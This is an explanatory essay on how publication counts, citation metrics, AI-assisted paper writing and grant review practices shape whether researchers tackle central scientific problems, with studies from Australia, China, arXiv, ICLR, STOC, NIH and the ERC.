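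Rushing isn't always bad, because other researchers get the result sooner and may be able to improve it. In structural biology, though, improving a protein structure usually means starting again with a new crystal. Suppose a careful team needs a year, while a hasty one publishes a rougher structure after six months. If another team then spends a year to produce the careful version, the field has used eighteen months of work instead of twelve. Hill and Stein find that later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

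Competition for credit therefore drew researchers towards important proteins, but made them work less carefully on them. Hill and Stein expect this pattern mainly where researchers agree in advance which projects will be important, and less where they are looking for a new line of inquiry. For many central problems, researchers are still looking for one. They may all agree that the origin of life matters but not on which experiment to do next, so there may be no obvious project to compete over.

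### What rewards people for tackling central problems?

Losing a race may also hurt researchers less than they fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), another study of structural biology, found that losing teams usually still published. They were only 2.6% less likely to do so than the winners, though they got less attention. This protects people who come second with a definite result, but not those who work on a problem for years and have no result.

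Prizes may encourage scientists to take greater risks. Foster and colleagues found that articles by the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry contained more new chemicals and new links than those of typical scientists. They think the hope of exceptional recognition best explains why scientists take as many risks as they do. That is plausible, but motives can't be determined from publication records, and the winners might have taken risks even without the hope of recognition.

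According to *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, scientists respond to curiosity, outside demand for their results, priority and reputation, and to a lesser extent to prizes and salary. If so, prizes may matter more for the reputation they bring than for the money or the ceremony.

Good exploratory work also needs reviewers who have time to recognise it. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model AI researchers who can either explore or write whatever reviewers are likely to accept, and reviewers who can either read carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. If most reviewers read carefully, researchers do better by exploring, and the number of submissions stays manageable. When most reviewers skim, easy papers become the better choice, and the extra submissions leave reviewers with even less time to read. Either situation can persist under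 the same rules, and someone who changes their behaviour alone may end up worse off. The numbers in the model are illustrative, so we can't use it to determine which situation any real field is in.

Suppose we add curiosity to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, so that a researcher values an hour on the central problem at *k* because they want to know the answer. They will stay with the problem as long as *k* is greater than *a*, the reward for an hour spent on papers. A small reward for papers therefore draws away only people with a mild interest in the problem, while a larger one also draws away people with a stronger interest. The most curious researchers stay but publish less, so they are the most likely to be passed over if hiring depends on the number of papers.

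## What happens when publications and citations decide careers and budgets?

Goodhart's law predicts that counting papers will become a worse way to judge research once jobs and money depend on the count. This is hard to check in most places because hiring committees don't publish how much weight they give to a paper, but in Australia and China the amount of money a paper brought in was once known.

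### What did researchers do when papers had a price?

From 1995, the Australian government took publications into account when it divided part of its research funding among universities. The formula had previously used only past research income and the number of postgraduate students, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. Researchers quickly worked out that each new paper was worth between A$761 and A$1,061 to their university. A paper in a leading journal earned no more than one in an obscure one. Linda Butler, a research analyst in Canberra, explains in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

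The easiest way to earn more under this rule was to write more papers and send them wherever editors would accept them. Butler reported signs of this in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003). Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journal articles, had grown by 25% in a decade, with the greatest growth in journals whose papers attract few citations. Meanwhile, Australia had dropped from sixth to tenth in a ranking of 11 developed countries by citation impact.

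The funding formula can't have started Australia's decline, because the country dropped to tenth between 1988 and 1993, before the government started paying for papers. Butler adds that the gap to ninth place kept widening, so the formula may have made the decline worse.

Researchers who redid the analysis in 2017 with longer time series rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that Australia's share of world research and the quality of its research both improved after the government began funding universities by results. In their view, if this kind of funding affects quality at all, it raises it. But the formula applied nationwide, so there was no comparable group of Australian universities without it, and it is hard to tell whether the formula caused either the improvement or the earlier decline.

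Even if Butler was right about the journals, the extra papers may have done little harm. As with disruptiveness, weak papers can lower a country's average without making its good ones worse. The formula did damage only if researchers wrote the extra papers instead of something better, and publication data don't show what they would otherwise have done.

Chinese universities went further and paid researchers directly. *Publish or Impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers the reward policies of 100 universities. Payments ranged from about $30 to $165,000 for a single paper, and in 2016 the average for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was nearly $44,000. Unlike the Australian formula, these schemes paid far more for papers in prestigious journals, so researchers had a reason to try for those journals as well as to publish often. Publishing in an ordinary indexed journal was still a much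 safer way to earn a payment.

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying for individual papers and asked evaluators to look at a few representative works instead of the total number of papers. The effect of this change is hard to isolate because the pandemic began at the same time and disrupted research everywhere. China's output has continued to grow since then, but research spending grew too and researchers still needed papers for promotion, so the growth doesn't show that the payments had no effect.

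### How can researchers raise their counts without discovering more?

There are several ways to improve a CV without finding out anything new:

- **Splitting results.** A laboratory that tests a drug on mice of three different ages can publish one paper or three. Critics call this "salami slicing".
- **Adding authors.** Three researchers who each write two papers a year can put all three names on every paper. Each of them then lists six papers a year instead of two. If the added authors contributed little or nothing, this is *honorary* or *gift authorship*.
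- **Self-citation.** Take Ben again, who has thirty papers with 3 citations each and so an *h*-index of 3. If he writes one more paper and cites all thirty in it, his index rises to 4. Nine such papers would bring him to 12, the top of Hirsch's suggested range for tenure.
- **Citation trading.** Ben and a colleague can agree to cite each other's papers instead. The effect on the index is the same, but an evaluator who subtracts self-citations won't catch it.

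Some cases are legitimate. Researchers may publish a method separately because others need it soon, and people who build on their own earlier work have to cite it. It is unclear how much these practices harm work on central problems. Someone who pads a CV in an afternoon may have more time for a hard problem than someone who spends a year on three safe but honest papers. But padding makes publication and citation counts less useful to committees and gives an advantage to people willing to do it.

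### Does each researcher really publish more than before?

According to the usual "publish or perish" story, researchers now have to publish more papers than earlier generations did, so they take less care over each one. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) tested whether they do publish more.

The number of papers on a CV depends on three things. If *N* researchers produce *P* different papers with an average of *k* authors each, and everyone lists every paper they are named on, then

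average papers per CV = (*P* × *k*) / *N*.

Suppose 100 researchers produce 200 papers a year, with three authors on each. Researchers then add an average of 200 × 3 / 100 = 6 papers a year to their CVs. If the average team grows to 4.5 authors and nothing else changes, they add 9. The average researcher now looks 50% more productive, although the group still produces 200 papers a year.

Leibel reconstructed the publication records of researchers in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand who began publishing in 1996 or later. The main analysis covers the first ten years of 90,735 careers, and the largest version covers more than 200,000 people. It leaves out physics and mathematics, where huge teams or alphabetical author lists make it hard to tell who did what.

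To find each person's output, Leibel divided the credit for every paper among its authors. An equal split would undersell junior researchers, who often do most of the work and appear first in the list. Leibel therefore gave the first author the largest share, the last author the next largest, and the middle authors less. With *n* authors, the first author's share is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / *n*.

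For a paper with three authors, this gives the first author 61% of the credit. With six authors the share is 41%, so doubling the team reduces the first author's credit by about a third, not half.

The table compares researchers who started in 2011–2014 with those who started in 1996–1999:

| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after dividing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
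| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 ways for each field, for example by switching databases or splitting credit equally among middle authors. The fall in the life sciences persisted across these checks, but the increase in chemistry did not. The result agrees with earlier work by Fanelli and Larivière, who found no increase in individual output over the twentieth century.

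Larger teams could explain the longer publication lists of the CNRS's new recruits just as well as salami slicing, the practice of splitting one study into several papers. The lists are therefore weak evidence of slicing, although some researchers took them as a sign of it. Leibel points out that researchers can also lengthen their CVs by collaborating more, without using the careless methods in Smaldino and McElreath's selection model.

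But Leibel's figures don't show that counting papers is harmless. Researchers may join more teams to lengthen their CVs, which would appear in the table as more authors per paper. If gift authorship has become more common, dividing the credit would also hide a real increase in what the working authors produce, though Leibel knows of no evidence for such a change. The figures also don't cover China, where the cash rewards were. Researchers can also choose safer problems while publishing at the same rate as before.

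If each researcher in a field publishes about as much as before, the field's output grows mainly because more people work in it. That growth comes less from individuals rushing to publish than from governments and universities training and hiring more researchers. Chu and Evans's worry about overcrowded fields could apply even if nobody feels pressure to publish faster.

### What changes when AI can write the paper?

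Leibel's records end in 2024. Gross and Bergstrom argue that committees can't see effort directly and have to infer it from results. Until recently, a paper usually took months of work, so a long list of papers at least showed effort. If an AI system can draft a plausible paper in a day, committees can no longer infer effort from the number of papers.

Reducing the work each paper takes could in principle help researchers solve central problems. Suppose a university expects two papers a year, and AI cuts the work on each from 800 hours to 200. A researcher can meet the requirement and have 1,200 hours left for something harder. But if the university hires whoever has the most papers, every applicant has a reason to use the saved time to write more of them. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether researchers have to reach a fixed standard or outdo each other.

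Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, used software to detect AI-written text in the abstracts of papers submitted to *Organization Science*, a management journal. The journal received 42% more papers in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023, leaving out both Decembers, and papers flagged as containing AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Gartenberg and colleagues then looked at whether publication targets had contributed. Since 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas has ranked business schools by how much they publish in a list of 24 journals, which includes *Organization Science*. Some schools published much more in these journals after the ranking appeared. The study paired 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar records before 2005 but reacted less. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the schools that had reacted more strongly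 to the ranking increased their AI-written submissions more than the others did. The pattern was similar without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

This is better evidence than a rise in submissions alone, because both groups could use the same tools and wrote for the same journal. Still, Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives noisy. Schools that took the ranking seriously in 2005 may also be more ambitious or quicker to adopt new technology.

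Editors had to read the extra papers, and they rejected most of them. They turned down 70% of papers with mostly AI-written abstracts without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI writing. They invited the authors to revise and resubmit only 3.2% of the mostly AI-written group, compared with 11.9% of the other. AI may not have made these papers weak. When the study compared papers by the same authors, the amount of AI writing no longer made a significant difference to the decision.

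### How large is the surge in papers?

The surge is clear on arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

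AI conferences have grown even faster. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, received about 12,000 papers for its 2025 meeting, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Hiemstra (2026) also gives 60,000 for 2027, but attaches a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou that lists 55,972. On either count, submissions roughly tripled in a year.

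Some authors seem to know little about what they submitted. An editor of the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. Because the editor chose only papers facing rejection, we can't infer from them how common the problem is.

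Economics looks calmer. In June 2026, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) compared growth before and after 2024, since the number of papers was rising long before AI:

| Papers | Growth per year, 2022–2024 | Growth per year, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics on arXiv | 14% | 19% |
| Statistics on arXiv | 9% | 14% |
| Machine learning on arXiv | 18% | 18% |
| Working papers of the US National Bureau of Economic Research | 5% | 9% |

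Growth sped up slightly in economics but not in machine learning. The *American Economic Review* received fewer submissions in 2025 than in 2018. These figures are evidence against a flood of AI-written papers, at least up to the spring of 2026.

*AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimated that by September between 25% and 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing. The number of working papers had grown substantially, but submissions to conferences and journals had grown less. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that AI researchers have many new questions as well as new tools, whereas economists don't necessarily have new questions or the data to answer them. Economists also have to present and defend their papers to colleagues, which makes it riskier to submit something they barely understand.

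Some of ICLR's growth probably comes from a booming field with plenty to investigate, so we shouldn't attribute all of the extra papers to padding. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) finds that output per author has risen since November 2022, but mostly because teams have grown, as in Leibel's data. Despite the increase in AI writing, papers don't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

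### Can a limit on submissions help?

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In September, staff and volunteer moderators faced almost 9,000 support tickets.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. Even a team of three could post six papers a month.

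In October, arXiv received 42,152 papers, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Part of the increase came from October being a day longer than September. The daily average rose by only about 1%, compared with the 3% or so a month we would expect at the pace of the previous two years. Submissions also vary from month to month for other reasons, so it is too early to tell whether the author cap is working.

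STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, has stricter rules for its 2027 meeting. Each author may appear on at most five papers, so every added name uses up one of that person's five places. Unlike arXiv's limit, this gives people a reason to turn down gift authorship. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. The video restores some of the evidence of understanding that the paper used to provide, because it is hard to explain a proof for half an hour without understanding it.

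STOC received 1,665 papers, according to its public list, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Its committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The rules may also have added to arXiv's October record, since they required authors to post their papers there before the 2 November deadline.

STOC's organisers say that AI makes it much easier to write papers that "make progress on or solve important open problems", even for authors who don't understand the problem. Committees use papers both to find good results and to decide which people to support, and AI damages the second use more. A correct proof of an important theorem is valuable whoever submits it, but it may no longer be a reason to hire that person. As output grows, more central problems could then be solved, but papers would be less useful to universities deciding whom to employ.

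Charging for submissions is another option. The American Economic Association raised its fee for non-members from $200 to $300 around 2019, and Goldsmith-Pinkham thinks this may help explain why its main journal hasn't regained its 2018 peak. In *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, a 2026 paper on software engineering research, however, Shaw, Maher and Webster expect that one AI conference's plan to charge $100 for every submission after the first will fail, and object that higher publication charges would deter poorer researchers most.

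### Have universities and funders found better ways to judge research?

In 2012, a group of journal editors and publishers drafted the best-known reform, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). They asked universities and funders not to judge a paper or its author by the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations that the journal's recent papers receive. A few heavily cited papers can raise that average, so it is a poor measure of any particular paper. Signing DORA doesn't oblige a university to stop counting papers, and the promotion policies that Lim and colleagues collected show that many universities still count them.

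Some funders have introduced *narrative CVs*, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose instead of listing every publication. This could help people who work on central problems, because they can explain why an experiment took four years and what it ruled out, effort that an ordinary CV wouldn't show. But narrative CVs take longer to assess and favour people who write well about themselves, and AI can now write them.

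Committees could also judge only a few works. Ben, with his thirty little-cited papers, would then have no advantage over Cleo, who has two famous ones. The details affect how people respond. If applicants choose their own best three papers, an extra weak paper does them no good but also no harm. The computer scientist John Hopcroft has suggested that evaluators pick three at random from the CV. Suppose someone has ten good papers and adds ten weak ones. The chance that all three picks are good falls from 100% to

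(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 11%.

Under this rule, padding a CV would be a serious mistake. Another computer scientist, Brian Randell, has proposed a lifetime ration that would allow each researcher only a few research articles per decade, or any number of rigorously reviewed surveys.

The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, called for evaluation based on three to five papers. Shaw and colleagues argue that the call did not succeed by itself because other pressures stayed in place. University rankings encourage universities to count papers in selective venues when they promote staff. Researchers then send more papers to those venues, get more rejections, and resubmit elsewhere. Reviewers have more to read and less time to judge anyone's work closely, so committees fall back on counting. New PhDs write about ten good papers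 because they come to believe they need that many to get an interview.

When a single department stops counting papers, its students bear the risk. If it encourages them to write three excellent papers, they may lose out when they apply to departments that still want ten. This risk is a good reason for departments to change together, and it may explain why individual pledges have achieved little.

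It is hard to find good evidence that any of these reforms changed which problems researchers choose. Most studies of research assessment measure papers, journals and citations, and a researcher could improve on all three without changing topic. A better study would follow similar researchers at universities that adopted a reform in different years, to test whether more of them took up the problems considered central in their field. It would also need to check what committees did, since a university can sign a declaration without changing how it hires.

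Even a perfectly enforced limit of three papers would solve only part of the problem. It would stop rewarding people for a fourth routine paper, which should help those who make slow progress. But someone who has spent five years on a hard problem without publishable results would still have nothing to submit, while a colleague who stayed with safe problems could easily submit three papers.

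## Do grant reviewers mark down novel proposals?

Researchers can win a grant for an idea before they have any results from it, which should help those who want to try a new approach to a central problem. But if reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas, fewer new approaches get funded, and applicants may stop proposing them.

Anecdotes can't settle whether reviewers mark down novel proposals, because panels also turn down many new ideas that would have failed. Many scientists are sure that novelty counts against a proposal, and some can name a famous discovery that they think a panel would reject today.

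### An experiment inside a real grant competition

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in the first round of a grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine (hormonal) disease and received 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages. The best 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance at $1 million of research money in the second round.

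The school recruited 142 of its own researchers as evaluators, about two-thirds of whom had never published on endocrine disease. Each rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical articles. A professional librarian chose each proposal's keywords, about 12 on average, from the standard list for indexing medical papers. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so if 6 of those pairs were new, for example, the proposal would be 9% novel.

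The most novel proposal would score an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. Scores rose with novelty at first, however, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Proposals with little novelty also scored poorly (Times Higher Education, *Highly novel research proposals 'being systematically rejected'*, 2016). In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about 7 places out of 150.

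The evidence for this penalty is weaker than one might expect from 2,130 random assignments. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they had to adjust for its topic, presentation and author's record. They had the information for these adjustments only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores for roughly 50 proposals, at about 14 scores each. Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and could have been due to chance. They argue that the adjustments remove other differences that had hidden the penalty. They may be right, but the result depends heavily on those adjustments.

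The experiment gives much firmer evidence about expertise. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Because the assignments were random, differences between the proposals can't explain this, and experts probably notice more problems. The choice of evaluator also affected the rankings. Ranking each proposal by its closest expert alone, instead of by all its evaluators, moved it by an average of 32 places.

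But experts on real panels aren't always harsher. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a study by the economist Danielle Li, which found that NIH applicants who cited panel members were more likely to win funding. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss proposals together, and either could explain why the results differ.

### Do researchers who take risks keep their grants?

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied whether researchers who held an R01, the standard NIH grant for a laboratory head's own project, got it renewed. They used renewals because rejected NIH applications aren't public. Their data cover 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which led to a renewal.

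Reviewers of a first application judge a plan, while reviewers of a renewal can also see what the first grant produced. Renewals therefore show how reviewers treat researchers who took risks after winning a grant. They exclude ideas that were too risky for the first panel, so the full penalty for novelty may be larger.

Azoulay and Greenblatt distinguish risk from novelty. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed stress and acid, so the idea was novel, but testing it was fairly straightforward. A project that uses familiar ideas can also be very likely to fail.

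They measured risk in four ways, using the papers from each grant. The last column compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after adjusting for differences between the researchers, their institutions and their grants.

| Sign of risk | Measure | Fall in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Citation gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
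| Disruption | CD index of the grant's most disruptive paper | 11.1 points |
| Changing direction | Share of keyword pairs new to the researcher's own work | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs absent from comparable NIH grants | 4.0 points |

Each measure has its problems, and critics dispute the CD index in particular. A large citation gap may mean that a researcher took a risk, or just that one paper was poor. But four such different measures are unlikely to show the same pattern by chance. Researchers who changed direction as proposed in their original application also faced about the same penalty as those who changed direction without saying so beforehand.

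Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates. Some of these researchers may have done worse work in ways that the data don't capture. Others may not have applied for renewal, though the NIH's overall success rates suggest that most did.

Novelty helped researchers get their grants renewed, by about as much as risk hurt them. The apparent conflict with the medical school experiment may come from how the two studies define novelty. Boudreau and colleagues counted keyword pairs that nobody had published before, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that first appeared in the previous three years, which would include a new topic that other laboratories had already taken up. A panel might reward researchers for joining a new area and still reject a proposal to start one. Researchers seeking renewal had also already published the novel work, so reviewers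 no longer had to guess whether it would succeed.

Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty for risk is too large. First, the penalty was generally larger for new investigators and for novel topics, where reviewers know less about what a project might be worth. Second, among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that were cited more often in patents. If panels held every grant to the same standard, we might expect the renewed ones to do about equally well. But the patent comparison uses averages, and a few very successful risky grants could raise the average even if panels treated borderline cases fairly.

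### Does it help if the funder asks for risky research?

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, began in 2007 with a mission to support "high risk/high gain" work. It gives researchers around €2 million over five years. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), Veugelers, Wang and Stephan examined applications from the ERC's first seven years.

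They couldn't read the proposals, so they looked at the applicants' earlier papers. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to journals from distant fields. In the previous five years, about 14% of applicants had published at least one paper that ranked in the most novel 1% of its field.

Applicants with at least one highly novel paper won about as often as everyone else. But people who publish a lot are more likely both to have such a paper and to win. Veugelers and colleagues therefore compared applicants with similar publication records in the same field and country, and found that those with a highly novel paper were less likely to win. Their estimates imply that such a paper would lower a 10% chance of winning to about 7%, and that a paper among the most cited 1% would raise it to about 20%.

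The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The published version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), also reports a larger penalty for people outside the top host institutions. *Does it pay to do novel science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2019) found something similar in a Swiss funding programme. Scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply, but they got lower ratings and won less often.

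The ERC leaves its panels free to decide what to fund, so its mission may not change their decisions much. One panel member advised applicants to remember feasibility and not to "be fooled by the ERC adage 'high risk, high gain'".

Rejection also seems to have changed what people worked on. Early-career applicants who reached the final round and lost later produced less highly novel research. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded, which would mean that incentives affected their choice of research. But they also had less money, so some may have wanted to pursue novel ideas and been unable to afford it.

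### Why do novel papers look weak at first?

Panels that judge applicants by their recent citations may underrate novel work even if they have nothing against it. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested the same measure of novelty on 1,056,936 papers from 2001, according to their summary.

Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, and also among the least cited. The successful ones took longer to be recognised. Over a short period, novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors. Researchers in other fields cited them unusually often, but those in their home field did not.

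A young applicant who published a very original paper two years ago may have few citations to show for it. The panel will probably consist of specialists from the applicant's own field, where people are slowest to cite such work.

### Are reviewers biased, or are they right?

Self-interest doesn't convincingly explain the medical school results. Evaluators who wanted to keep rivals out should have been hardest on novel proposals close to their own work, but Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of this. Senior evaluators were no harsher than junior evaluators on proposals close to their own work. Self-interest may matter more at agencies where reviewers know who the applicants are.

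Boudreau and colleagues think evaluators misunderstood the most novel proposals because people judge new ideas by what they already know. Christoph Riedl, one of the team, told Times Higher Education that there are limits to what the human mind can take in. Doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the penalty for novelty. But the evidence for misunderstanding is indirect, because the team mostly infers it from the failure of other explanations.

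Reviewers could also be right that very novel proposals tend to be worse bets. Boudreau and colleagues can't rule this out because they never observed how good the proposals were. They object that novel ideas have more varied results, so accurate reviewers should have given them more varied scores, which didn't happen. This objection seems weak, because reviewers who know that most novel ideas fail, but can't tell which ones will succeed, could reasonably give them all a fairly low score.

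Citation evidence also doesn't establish whether reviewers are too pessimistic about novel proposals. Novel papers are cited more than others on average in the long run, which suggests that reviewers are too pessimistic, but this comparison includes only projects that led to a paper. If novel projects fail more often before that stage, the average novel proposal could still be worth less than an ordinary one.

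A funder should also consider how valuable a project's success would be. It supports thousands of projects, so it can accept many failures if a few successes are valuable enough. Reviewers who concentrate on whether each project will work may reject proposals that would benefit the funder's portfolio.

### Can panels pick winners at all?

The best-known evidence in favour of panels comes from Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which covered more than 130,000 funded NIH grants. Grants with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' past records. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. So reviewers seem to learn something from a proposal that isn't in the CV.

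Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in 2016. They kept only grants that had scored in the top 20%, since the NIH now funds few others, and found that scores within this group predicted later productivity poorly. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes similar results from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. If you picked one grant that produced a highly cited paper and one that didn't, the first would have had the better score only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

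Both sides could be right if panels are good at separating strong proposals from hopeless ones but bad at ranking the strong ones. Studies of funded grants can't test this properly, because nobody sees what the rejected projects would have achieved. A partial exception came when US stimulus money let the same institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cut-off. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants that had met it.

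None of this tells us whether panels treat novelty fairly. A panel could rank ordinary proposals well and still undervalue unusual ones.

### Would a lottery be fairer?

If reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. In some versions, the funder accepts the best proposals outright and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

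The funding cut-off is certainly unreliable. In an Australian competition that Haining Wang describes, 59% of the 620 winners would have lost under some other set of reviewers. New Zealand's Health Research Council already allocates one of its schemes by lottery, and applicants to that scheme favour the lottery by about two to one. Scientists elsewhere tend to reject a pure lottery but accept one after peer review.

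This shows that researchers will tolerate lotteries, not that lotteries fund better or more novel work. A lottery replaces the luck of who reads a proposal with an openly random draw, which may be fairer and could save reviewers time. But it can't help a novel proposal that reviewers mark down enough to reject before the draw.

A lottery could also help researchers study peer review. If chance decides which of several similar proposals get money, a funder can follow the winners and losers to learn what the grants achieved. The funder could also include some very novel proposals that reviewers had scored poorly, to test whether the reviewers were right.

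### What about golden tickets?

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Each reviewer gets only one, so they will probably save it for a proposal they strongly believe in. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. The published study of Villum's scheme is based on grant holders' accounts of how they saw risk, so it doesn't show whether golden tickets lead to better projects being funded.

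Haining Wang tested golden tickets, which let one reviewer approve a proposal despite the others' low scores, on papers rejected by the AI conference ICLR, because it publishes every reviewer's score. Suppose, with invented scores, that paper A gets 8, 3 and 3 while paper B gets 6, 6 and 5. A golden ticket would probably select A because one reviewer strongly supports it, while a funder that worked further down its ranked list would choose B, which has the higher average.

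The study covered 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024. It compared different ways of choosing which of them to accept if the conference had taken 10% more papers each year. The table shows how much more the chosen papers were cited over two years than papers picked by lottery.

| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points |
|---|---|
| Highest average score (the runners-up) | 6.6 |
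| Highest single score | 5.6 |
| Most disagreement between reviewers | 1.9 (could be chance) |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 (could be chance) |

The runners-up beat the papers with only one enthusiastic reviewer by nearly 8 points. Choosing by the highest single score also worked well, but apparently because papers with one high score tend to have high averages. Among papers with the same average score, having a reviewer who thought the paper good enough to accept made no clear difference.

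This is useful evidence against assuming that a lone supporter knows something the others missed. It's weaker evidence against golden tickets, because the reviewers were judging finished papers, not proposals, and didn't have to decide whether to use a ticket. Reviewers give up nothing by scoring a paper highly, but using their only ticket means they can't use it on any other proposal. Haining Wang also could not find a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

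Average citations are also a problematic outcome measure. Supporters of golden tickets hope for an occasional breakthrough, which may barely affect the average. Novel papers also tend to be cited late, so two years may be too soon to recognise the best ones. The runners-up were still ahead after three years, but that may be too soon as well.

Neither remedy directly targets novelty. Funding the runners-up relies on the same average scores, so any penalty for novelty remains. Golden tickets help proposals that divide a panel, but Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. If everyone on a panel finds an idea unconvincing, nobody will use a ticket on it.

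### Can a funder select for novelty directly?

Some funders set aside money for unusual research, but most applicants still have to get through an ordinary panel. In 2021, the NIH made 106 awards through its high-risk programmes, equal to about 1.4% of the number of R01-type awards that year.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a measure of each proposal's novelty so they can take it into account. This might make them less quick to dismiss unfamiliar ideas. But if the measure affected who won, Goodhart's law would apply, and applicants could add an unusual method or disease to a routine project. A funder that wants to solve a central problem would also need to look beyond the keywords, since a new attempt at an old problem may combine familiar ones.

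## Do short grants discourage long attempts?

A researcher who gets an unusual proposal past a review panel still has only a few years to show that it works. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) examined 222,041 grants to researchers at large US universities between 2000 and 2012. The median grant lasted three years, and grants of more than six years were extremely rare. Anyone who needs longer has to win more funding before they finish.

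### How does a grant set a deadline?

Researchers face pressure to show results before they receive a grant. NIH's standard R01 grants last up to five years, and MTSU's *NIH R01 General Guidelines* (2025) lists "strong preliminary data" among the features of successful proposals. Applicants therefore need to have done some of the work already, perhaps with money left over from an earlier grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) says this has led many NIH applicants to propose research that is already quite advanced.

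Grant holders then have to send NIH a progress report every year. University of Pennsylvania's *The Fundamentals of NIH RPPRs* describes it as an account of scientific progress, significant changes and plans for the next year, so a researcher can use it to explain why an experiment failed. Renewal is harder without papers. Legacy Health's *Progress Report Publication List* explains that applicants for renewal must list the publications the project has produced since its last competitive review.

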